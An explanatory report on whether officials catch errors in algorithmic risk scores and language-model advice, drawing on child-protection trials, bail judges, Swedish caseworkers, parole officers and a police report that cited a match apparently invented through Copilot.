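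Similar declines have occurred elsewhere. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) found that the initial effect of Allegheny County's score partly faded. In Kentucky, judges released more people before trial when risk scores became mandatory, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. An evaluation that stops after six months can therefore overstate a tool's lasting effect on decisions.

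### A trial that followed the children

A randomized trial in another large county, in Colorado, gives stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported by callers between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly assigned households to two groups. Teams could see the score for every report about a family in the first group, but almost never for families in the second.

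Teams of about five people heard the caller's report, then looked up the score and discussed the case until they agreed. They did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

By the usual measures, staff ignored the scores they had looked up. Whether or not they had the score, they investigated about 30% of cases and were about as likely to investigate children with low scores as children with high ones.

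The law explains part of this, because staff had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and a low score. They also could not investigate a complaint that did not amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score. In addition, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

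Yet children in the group with scores later had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The average was 0.17 admissions per child in the group without scores and 0.034 lower in the group with them, a difference of 21% (p = 0.068; 95% confidence interval from about 43% lower to about 2% higher). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index.

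This is probably because staff chose different children at each level of risk. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards. Teams with the score therefore seem to have judged better which children needed a visit, without simply choosing those with the highest scores.

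Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history and left staff freer to consider what had changed. Notes from teams with the score were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The notes are weaker evidence than the hospital data, because staff do not write down everything they consider. The researchers also cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have led staff to think about the past.

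The score may also have reduced differences in how teams treated Black children and other children. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores, while teams that saw it investigated both groups at comparable rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

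Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon sessions, led the development of the Colorado score and helps to lead the research programme that includes the trial. Random assignment protects the main comparison from much of the bias this could cause, but a replication by researchers unconnected to the tool would be valuable.

### Why the field studies disagree

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the trial in Douglas County that produced the meeting transcripts. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide* reports that teams decided half of the referrals with the score and half without it. Grimon and Mills report that the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial had too little data to show whether children were better off, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

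The method of random assignment also weakened the Douglas County trial. Researchers assigned teams by day, so a family reported again could switch groups. If each report had an even chance of going to a team with the score, a family with three reports had an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of having at least one go to a team that saw the score. The two groups therefore became more alike over time, especially for families with many reports. The Colorado trial avoided this by keeping each household in its original group.

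When teams see the score may matter as well. Douglas County teams looked it up after reaching a first decision, so it could affect the outcome only if somebody was willing to reconsider that decision. In the Colorado trial, teams saw the score before their main discussion, so it could influence which questions they asked. This timing could plausibly explain the difference, but neither trial varied it to test that.

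The studies also measured different outcomes. Haim and Vaithianathan mostly counted decisions, while Grimon and Mills could link their Colorado cases to hospital records. If Grimon and Mills had counted only investigations, they would have concluded that the score had almost no effect.

### What pushes officials one way or the other

Officials have most reason to follow a recommendation when departing from it takes extra time or puts them at risk. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk report unless the team explains why that is unnecessary. A team with 15 minutes for each case would probably accept some recommendations just to avoid writing the explanation. The rule might still help if the score is better than the team's judgement, but a rise in agreement would not show that staff had been persuaded.

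Inexperience may have a similar effect. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline made decisions that matched the tool's scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a report for investigation, even after the researchers accounted for the score and other features of the case. Newer workers may rely on the score because they have less experience to draw on. They may also have learned to judge cases with the score in front of them, so that it shapes their decisions even when they do not consciously defer to it.

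The Douglas County transcripts suggest that staff set a score aside more readily when they have already decided, when it omits something they think is essential, or when it falls in the middle of the scale. Snow's interviews suggest that people use a tool more readily if they understand it and have had a chance to change it. Officials are most likely to use recommendations selectively when they already have a firm opinion and nobody asks them to justify accepting a recommendation that agrees with it.

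If an office asks staff to record a judgement before they see the recommendation, it can tell whether the recommendation influenced them or they would have agreed with it anyway. But people who have written down an answer may become reluctant to change it, so it would be safer to do this for a random sample of cases and show staff the recommendation from the start in the rest.

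## Whether overrides correct errors or add new ones

An office that records what staff thought before and after they saw recommendations can tell how often the recommendations changed their minds. To find out whether their decisions improved, the office also has to count how many wrong recommendations they overturned and how many right ones.

### Counting corrections and new errors

The sum is simplest for a yes-or-no recommendation, such as whether to pay a claim, because anyone who overturns a wrong answer arrives at the right one. Suppose a system makes *N* recommendations and a share *e* of them are wrong. Reviewers overturn a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. The errors they remove, minus the errors they add, come to:

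Net gain = *N* × [*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*]

Reviewers can catch most of a system's errors and still add more than they correct. Suppose a system advises on 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations (60%), but they also overturn 5% of the 950 right ones, which adds about 48 errors. The office ends up with about 68 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if the reviewers had accepted every recommendation.

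Reviewers with this record correct as many errors as they add when the system's error rate is *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7%. In the table, the reviewers and the 1,000 claims stay the same, and only the system changes.

| System's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net gain | Share of right answers they could overturn and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | +80 | 15% |
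| 10% | 60 | 45 | +15 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | −37 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 | 0.6% |

A department that buys better software can therefore turn useful reviewers into harmful ones, even though they work exactly as before.

The formula counts every error equally, which is often unreasonable. Suppose reviewers can overturn refusals but not payments. They can then correct wrongful refusals, but may also add payments to people who do not qualify. If the office thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the 30 corrections count as 60 and outweigh the 48 new errors.

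Reviewers can also telephone claimants before changing anything, an option the formula leaves out. In the first example, this would mean calling about 78 claimants, one for each claim the reviewers doubt. If the calls resolve those doubts, the reviewers keep all 30 corrections and add no errors.

If all errors count equally, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. In this example, 30 of 77.5 overrides (39%) are right. An office can estimate this share by rechecking a sample of overrides, without knowing how often the system is wrong.

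### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As the system improved, the share of errors that reviewers catch would probably fall below 60%, because the developers are likely to fix the obvious faults early and leave the reviewers with the subtle ones.

The rarer errors are, the more evidence a reviewer needs to conclude that a recommendation is wrong. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one. A warning sign, such as an odd date on a payslip, must then be more than 19 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones before an error is more likely than not. If only 1% are wrong, the sign must be more than 99 times as common. As errors become rarer, a sensible reviewer who knows the error rate will therefore let more doubtful cases pass, including some errors.

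People also seem more likely to miss things they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. An official who reads claims has a harder job in one respect, because nobody can describe in advance what the error will look like.

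Managers may be able to help staff find errors in data. Klein, Goodhue and Davis (1997), in *Can Humans Detect Errors in Data?*, disputed the common view that database users are bad at noticing mistakes. In their laboratory experiment, explicit goals and incentives for finding errors affected how well people found them. That is a good reason to tell caseworkers that checking the data is part of their job. But a reward for finding errors could also lead staff to overturn more correct recommendations, so an office that offers one should count both the errors found and the correct recommendations overturned.

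### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County gave staff false scores about children in danger. No agency would do this deliberately, so the incident is the closest thing to a field test of whether officials catch errors.

The county's screening tool covers reports that Pennsylvania law lets staff either investigate or dismiss (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). When the tool launched in August 2016, its score was based on two predictions: that somebody would report the child again, and that the authorities would remove the child from home. The screen showed the highest score on either prediction for any child in the family. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen also marked the report as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

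De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the software searched the county's databases during the call for the family history the model needed, and some of these searches wrongly returned zero. The model could therefore score a parent with several earlier cases as if they had none. Scores could also change without an error, for example when staff later named a different person as the alleged perpetrator, but this probably mattered less.

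The fault lasted until February 2019. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the staff who took the calls did not know about it, although they could look up the correct history in a separate data system.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. The researchers then examined staff decisions up to December 2017, leaving out reports that staff were legally required to investigate. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated all reports with the same score alike.

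Staff did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations support these decisions. The county went on to provide services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

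Staff also investigated the most serious reports at about the same rate whether the mandatory mark appeared or was wrongly missing, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less good at rejecting false alarms. They overrode the mark and did not investigate in 43% of the reports marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all reports marked mandatory. This is fairly weak evidence that they could tell right marks from wrong ones.

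These percentages cannot go into the net-gain formula because a "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced from the right data. That score may still be a poor guide to the child's situation, and a screener may have been right to depart from it.

### Did the screeners notice the fault?

A later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, gives reason to doubt that staff recognized the bad scores as wrong. It found that the errors were not random but partly predictable from other facts about the case. This makes sense, since a value wrongly recorded as zero can only distort the score of a family that has some history to leave out.

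Researchers compared reports with the same corrected score. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low (coefficient 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.64). Among investigated reports, the odds that the county provided services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score was too low. These families were apparently in more trouble than the corrected score indicated. Staff may have responded to what they heard on the telephone and read in the files without suspecting that the displayed score was wrong.

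This makes no difference to the child, but it matters a good deal to the county, because sound decisions on single cases did not reveal a fault that lasted two and a half years. Comparing displayed scores with recalculated ones every month would have revealed it much sooner.

In the later analysis, screeners seemed more likely to investigate when a mandatory mark appeared by mistake, and those investigations less often led to services. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. However, there were only 41 such reports, and the result did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Even if the effect is real, screeners may have investigated without believing the mark, because they had to go to a supervisor to close the report but not to investigate it.

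Staff narrowed a racial gap in investigation rates that the tool would have produced alone. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen them by displayed score, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest. With staff deciding, it investigated 62% and 53%. The data do not show whether the narrower gap came from more accurate decisions.

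De-Arteaga and her co-authors suspected that the screeners had coped well because many of them had learned the job before there was a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners with 16 junior screeners who had joined after the tool's launch and 49 temporary staff. For reports without a mandatory mark, screeners were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when a score of the same value was correct. The difference was 15 percentage points for junior staff and 14 for both senior and temporary staff. The newcomers followed the score a little more closely overall, but there is no sign that this made them worse at dealing with its errors.

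When a score was too high, staff in the whole sample were only about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate the report than one with a correct score of the same value. A score that is too low is easier to contradict. A screener who finds four earlier investigations in the file of a family scored 5 can see the conflict. If the score is 15 and the file is nearly empty, the screener has to notice that something is missing, and may suppose that the model draws on more information. Staff may also prefer an unnecessary visit to the risk of leaving a child in danger.

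A similar accident happened in Maryland, where people miscalculated some of the recommended sentences that judges receive. Fogliato and colleagues summarise a 2012 study of these errors by Shawn Bushway and others, which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. For violent offences, judges also became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low. So people don't always catch low errors and miss high ones. Which errors they catch probably depends on which mistake they most want to avoid.

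### Judges who overrode an algorithm

One detailed study of whether overrides improve decisions concerns bail judges in one American city. Unlike civil servants, judges have no line manager to approve a departure from the recommendation, and some have to win elections. But like many caseworkers, these judges read a short report with a score on it, compare it with the rest of the file and decide quickly.

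In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Each defendant's report gave two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The highest score for a new arrest produced a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. They usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

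Checking these decisions is difficult because nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if the judge had released him. The court assigned cases almost at random among judges working the same shifts, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The more lenient judges released many people whom stricter ones would have detained, and the researchers used what happened after those releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

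The comparison also had to be fair to both strict and lenient judges, since a judge who releases hardly anyone will see little misconduct whether or not they choose well. So the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge but chosen which ones.

On average the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, with misconduct 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose at random.

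The judges who were good at overriding did so about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A judge's override rate therefore does not show whether the judge is good at overriding. Both groups had similar experience, but the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm had left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted misconduct poorly, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff, which predicted it well. They also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. According to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), after a weaker judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the judge's release rate for other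 people fell by roughly 12 percentage points within two work periods. Better judges showed no such drop.

The researchers surveyed the judges about what they considered when setting bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The judges may partly have given the answers they thought they should, but their answers fit the court data.

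The law in this city allows judges to consider very little besides missed hearings and new arrests, and the results held up when the researchers measured misconduct in several ways. Both points weaken the objection that judges may care about other things. That objection would be harder to answer for a benefits office, where officials may properly consider hardship, fairness and cost.

Election pressure changed judges' decisions without improving them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

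Laboratory work is consistent with the average result for judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's prediction did better than those who didn't see one, but worse than the algorithm itself. A recommendation can therefore improve people's decisions even if their overrides make the final result less accurate than the algorithm's own prediction.

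### Why Swedish caseworkers departed from the advice

Caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service, who are civil servants, use an algorithm that estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find a job within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search alone and that the rest join a programme such as coaching or vocational training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, and talks to the jobseeker in a remote meeting before deciding.

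In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers book a time slot and cannot choose whom they meet, so Rambjer too could compare caseworkers who had similar cases. Caseworkers departed from the recommendation 13.5% of the time.

The algorithm was not hard to outperform, since it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It had few facts about each jobseeker, so it relied heavily on facts about their postcode area. Its training data were also poor. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20% to 25% contained notes of a job or full-time course that was missing from the register. The agency replaced this version in April 2023.

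Even so, the caseworkers did worse than the algorithm. One aim of the service is to give programmes to those who most need them, so the people left to search alone should be those who can manage without one. Among the people caseworkers left to search alone, the share in full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The raw shares are almost identical, at 56.5% for the caseworkers and 56.6% for the algorithm, but caseworkers sent more people to programmes, and the smaller, more selective group they left to search alone should have done better.

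Caseworkers did half a point worse than random selection according to the paper's text, but half a point better according to its results table. The table is probably right, since it also shows that 71% of caseworkers did better than random.

The caseworkers' departures also did badly on the other aim, which is to get as many people as possible into work. They could have done well on this despite doing badly on need, because the person most at risk is not always the one a course would help most. After six months, full-time employment was 1.4 percentage points lower at the average rate of departure than with no departures. After a year the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some of the early loss may have come from people who were busy with a programme and not yet looking for work, but Rambjer finds that most of it came from the caseworkers' choice of people.

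The most useful evidence comes from the reasons caseworkers had to give, often in their own words, when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance. Rambjer sorted these reasons and checked how many of the people left to search alone had found full-time work within six months. The benchmark is the 55.6% of all jobseekers who could be expected to do so without a programme.

| Caseworker's reason | Jobseekers | Difference from 55.6%, in percentage points |
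|---|---|---|
| Already has some work, or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding a job | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help from a body that employers and unions pay for | 295 | −16.5 |
| Ineligible because of a seat on a company board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Does not want the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

A job offer, which was not in the algorithm's data, is very strong evidence that someone will find work. A caseworker's opinion of their chances is also useful evidence, but much weaker. When caseworkers overrode the recommendation because people did not want to take part, those people were far less likely than average to find work. They may have needed the recommended help, although nobody can say whether it would have worked for unwilling people.

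The two rows about company boards and outside help should not count against the caseworkers' judgement, because neither involved a prediction that the jobseeker would soon find work. In the first, the caseworkers were applying an eligibility rule, and in the second, the jobseeker already had support.

The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a gap that Rambjer finds larger than the difference in their job prospects would justify. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by sending 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of Swedish-born people to programmes. Employment then fell slightly among the Swedish-born and did not clearly change among immigrants. Whether the overrides count as corrections or errors therefore depends on whether officials judge them by the gap or by employment.

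### Stricter and looser supervision on parole

Parole officers in the US state of Georgia appear to have done better, but the evidence is harder to interpret. An algorithm scored people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision, but officers could choose a stricter or looser one. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were close to a boundary between levels.

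| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose looser supervision | 941 | 63% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences in age, criminal record and other characteristics, stricter supervision was associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Looser supervision made no clear difference.

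An officer who overrides the score also changes how the person is supervised, which makes it hard to tell whether the override was correct. Frequent meetings might keep anybody out of trouble, in which case officers could have chosen people at random and got the same result. The overrides that loosened supervision are more informative, and they give a hint of real judgement. If close supervision does prevent arrests, people who got less of it should have been arrested more often, unless the officers had picked those who could do without it.

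The result is only a hint, because the officers chose whom to override. The people who got stricter supervision were somewhat older and had fewer past arrests for drugs and property crime, which may be why they stayed out of trouble. The researchers adjusted for the records they had, but not for what officers learned in conversation. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers were stricter with people they considered dangerous, so the true benefit may be larger than it appears. That is possible, but the data cannot establish it. Powell also works for the department that supervises these people.

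### Passport staff and face recognition

In all these cases, officials had information that the software lacked. In an older experiment, passport staff had only the same evidence as the software.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested a system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. The software compared an applicant's photograph with a large database and listed the people who looked most similar. A member of staff then decided whether any of them was the applicant under another name. Participants made errors on more than half of decisions about adult faces and more than 60% of those about children. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, while specialist examiners with long training did better than both groups by 20 percentage points.

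The software listed only people who looked like the applicant, so it had already removed the easy cases. Daily practice did not help, perhaps because officers seldom learned which of their answers were wrong.

Face recognition has improved greatly since those error rates were measured. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, found that the best algorithm they tested was about as good as the best people. Combining its answer with that of one trained examiner gave better results than combining the answers of two examiners. The examiners judged the photographs without seeing the algorithm's answers, and the researchers combined them afterwards. A passport officer who starts from the software's list does not judge independently in that way.

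### What the successful catches have in common

The clearest successes involved independent information, meaning facts about the case that the model did not use or that reached the official by another route. Allegheny's screeners had heard the caller and could open records that the faulty searches had missed. Swedish caseworkers learned of job offers. The better judges seem to have used facts about mental health and money well. The payroll check that HMRC dropped and then restored also worked because it provided independent information.

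In some systems, officials always have information that the model lacks. Grimon and Mills explain that in the Colorado trial of a child protection score, the written details of a new report never reached the state's servers, so the developers could not have built them into the model. Staff always knew those details before they saw the score.

An official who has only the model's own inputs can still catch a typing error or a sum that makes no sense. But the model has usually been trained on many more cases than the official has seen, so an official who draws a different conclusion from the same facts needs some reason to think this case is different.

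The reason for an override must also be strong, especially if the system is rarely wrong. A signed employment contract may well justify immediately overriding a prediction of long unemployment, but a confident manner in a meeting will not. When the evidence falls in between, the official can ask before deciding, as the caseworker did with Ruth's benefit flag.

The weaker judges read the same reports as the better ones but drew the wrong conclusions from them, so having the information is not enough. They could not easily have discovered their mistakes from their own cases, because a judge who wrongly detains someone never finds out. A court or benefits office that wants better overrides would have to follow up a sample of them and tell each official how theirs turned out.

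## Whether officials catch wrong answers in generated text

Some officials now get written advice from language models. For example, when a caseworker asks whether a client can deduct the cost of a taxi to hospital, the model gives an answer, a reason and sometimes a link to the rule. In one respect this is easier to check than a risk score that predicts future events, because the rule already exists and the caseworker can read it.

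In other respects, generated text is harder to check than a score. A three-paragraph answer can contain a dozen claims, and one of them may be wrong. An office can learn from past cases how often a score of 18 is followed by a removal, but a new answer to a new question has no such record. A wrong answer can also be fluent and include a plausible reason.

A citation helps only if someone opens the source and checks that it supports the answer for the particular client. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from California's food-assistance rules. A client over 60 who receives certain federal benefits can deduct travel to a medical appointment, but a younger client who is not legally disabled cannot. The same answer, with the same genuine citation, could therefore be right for one client and wrong for the other. A recent federal law also ended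 eligibility for many refugees and people granted asylum, so an answer that accurately reflects an older manual may now be wrong.

### A trial with 125 caseworkers

Gosciak and colleagues tested how well caseworkers cope with wrong answers in generated text. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in California that help clients apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (food stamps). The caseworkers were not civil servants and did not decide claims. They had about four years' experience on average and had to know a dozen or more programmes, so few could be expert in this one.

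Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. To make the questions difficult, the researchers took the topics from records of mistakes that government agencies had made in real cases. Two experts in checking such cases confirmed each correct answer.

The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to see only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. Language models had written the suggestions in advance, without citations. The researchers decided which caseworkers saw a correct suggestion and which saw an incorrect one, so they could set the overall accuracy of the suggestions at ten levels, from 53% to 100%. The results show how people respond to an assistant of a given accuracy, so they remain useful as models improve.

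| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Caseworkers guessing at random would have scored 20% to 25%. The suggestions clearly helped, but caseworkers with the best ones could have scored 98% by copying them all. The gains also shrank as the suggestions improved, with the high group scoring only three points above the medium group, a difference that could be due to chance. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau".

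On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without help answered 38% correctly. Seeing a correct suggestion for a question raised accuracy to 73%, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. Caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions throughout the test still answered just 65% of the hard questions correctly.

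The two-thirds figure is less certain than it looks, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers classified questions as easy or hard by how well the unaided group answered them, so luck in that group's answers probably makes the fall look somewhat larger than it was. They also chose the most plausible wrong suggestion they could find for each question, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

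### Trusting too much and too little

The caseworkers could not tell a good assistant from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between the suggestions' perceived and actual accuracy. Caseworkers agreed with suggestions at about the same rate regardless of quality, and those who had often agreed in the past continued to do so. Years of experience made little difference to their performance.

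A simple calculation shows how this could produce both kinds of error. Suppose caseworkers adopt a fixed share *f* of suggestions, whether right or wrong, and answer the other questions from memory:

Caseworkers' accuracy = *f* × accuracy of suggestions + (1 − *f*) × unaided accuracy

A value of 0.56 for *f* matches the result for high-quality suggestions, since 0.56 × 98% + 0.44 × 49% = 76%. The same value gives 57% for the low-quality group, which is what the caseworkers scored, and 70% for the medium group, which scored 73%. On the 35 questions, it gives 73% when the suggestion was correct, which matches the observed figure, and 17% when it was wrong, compared with about 20% observed.

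Caseworkers could have got almost the same scores without any ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, although this does not prove that they chose at random which to follow. Someone who adopts 56% of all suggestions, whether right or wrong, adopts too many wrong ones and too few right ones. Persuading caseworkers to trust the assistant more would lead them to adopt more of both. If they adopted 80%, accuracy with high-quality suggestions would rise from 76% to 88%, but accuracy on questions with a wrong suggestion would fall from 17% to 8%.

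Only some of the errors count as automation bias. Many caseworkers who got an easy question wrong probably knew the rule but followed the suggestion instead. On hard questions, most did not know enough to question the suggestion, and the test did not let them find out more.

The suggestions did not save time either, as the median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without. More than a third of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, but the results were similar without those participants, and caseworkers in a busy office may be just as distracted.

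### When the assistant knows more than the staff

Overruling a very accurate assistant from memory is usually a mistake. Suppose an assistant answers 98% of 1,000 questions correctly, a caseworker answers 49% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Only the assistant will be right on about 500 questions (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.51), and only the caseworker on about 10 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.49). A caseworker who always used their own answer would therefore lose about 50 correct answers for each one gained.

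Even so, staff who copy every answer will pass on all of the assistant's mistakes, which at a 2% error rate means 200 wrong answers to 10,000 questions. To find those mistakes, staff need to look up the rule rather than rely on memory, or notice a fact that the assistant did not have, such as the client's age. The trial did not test either skill under normal conditions, so it does not show how many wrong answers caseworkers would catch with a manual at hand.

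Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for questions with serious consequences, such as whether a client is eligible, and should check what they tell clients and cite a source for it. This advice is sensible if the office gives them time to follow it. An office that cannot check every answer could at least check those that would lead a client not to apply, because a client who wrongly stays away may never learn that the answer was wrong.

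The chatbot that inspired the trial was not yet this accurate. It answered 85% of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when it had to reply without the answer options. Many of the failed replies dwelt on minor details and did not answer the question. A caseworker may notice this kind of fault, unlike a false statement, without knowing the rule.

### The chatbot in daily use

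Nava PBC, the company that built the chatbot, also tried it in real work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. This version took its answers from sources that staff had approved, and it linked to those sources so that caseworkers could check the answers.

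The pilot shows how much people used the chatbot but not whether they caught its mistakes. About 65% of those with access tried it, and they asked an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use fell over time. Chen and colleagues say that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, but that estimate comes from the trial rather than the pilot. It is a relative increase, from an average of 49% to 70%. They also say that newer staff benefit most, but the published trial does little to support this, since it found only a weak link between experience and improvement.

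Nava PBC reports that some caseworkers avoided the tool because they feared passing on outdated rules. They wanted every answer to show when it was last updated, and some preferred to check each programme's official website. These caseworkers were judging the data behind the tool, although by the usual measures this would count as low use. Others forgot that the tool existed or thought they already knew the answer.

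### Why asking again is a poor check

An official who has no time to open the source might check an answer by asking the model again. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gives reason to doubt that this works. She had the language model GPT-4o assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked British prime ministers. She used eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included worked examples.

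All eight set-ups gave the same topic for about three-quarters of the questions. On 191 of those, or roughly a fifth, their shared answer differed from the human coders' answer. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but the eight set-ups were all versions of one model and could easily make the same mistakes. Disagreement is more informative, since the accuracy of Yorke's main set-up rose from 70% to 79% when she kept only the questions on which all eight agreed. An official who gets two different answers therefore has good reason to open the source, but getting the same answer twice is only a weak reason to skip that check.

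Offices may also let software decide which outputs a person sees, for example those to which the model gives a low probability. Yorke applied the same cut-off to all eight set-ups, and it would have sent a reviewer 0.9% of the 1,200 outputs under one and 41% under another, although the set-ups were almost equally accurate. Part of the spread may come from how she extracted the probabilities, since in some set-ups they may have belonged to text before the answer. An office could extract them the same way without noticing, and its reviewers would never see most of the errors.

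### A football match that never happened

In November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv without away fans. The city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, police and others advise on public events, had decided on 16 October to exclude them, as West Midlands Police had recommended. After heavy criticism, the group met again on 24 October to consider a written report from the force.

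According to that report, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two teams had not played each other. Someone at the force told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

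The letter lists eight inaccuracies in the report, and people can make most of these errors without AI. For example, the report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The force's own records put the number at about 2,000, and the Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one Maccabi supporter who had been thrown into a canal.

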